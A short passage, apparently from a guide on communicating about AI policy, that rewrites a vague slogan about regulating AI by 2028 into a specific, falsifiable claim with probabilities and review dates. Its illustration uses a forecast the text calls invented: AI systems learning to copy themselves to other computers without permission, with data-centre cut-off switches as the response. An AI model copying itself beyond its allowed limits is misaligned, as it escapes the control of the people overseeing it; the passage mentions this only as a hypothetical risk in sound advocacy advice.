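Take the claim "If we don't regulate AI by 2028, it will be too late." It doesn't say which regulation, too late for what, or how anyone knows. Using the invented forecast from the earlier example about data centres, a campaigner could say this instead:

"AI systems may learn to copy themselves to other computers without permission between two and five years from now. Before then, every large data centre needs a tested way to cut off a system that is out of control. Passing the law and installing the equipment will take two and a half years. If the government starts today, there are about five chances in six that we will be ready. If it waits a year, the chance is one in two, and if it waits two years, one in six. We will publish test results every six months. If models still can't manage the first steps of copying themselves by the end of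 2028, we will move these dates later and say so."

A speaker with ten seconds can shorten this to "If we start now, the odds are five to one in our favour, but if we wait a year, they drop to even." This version is at least as urgent as the original, which gives a minister no reason to act either before the end of 2027 or after it.
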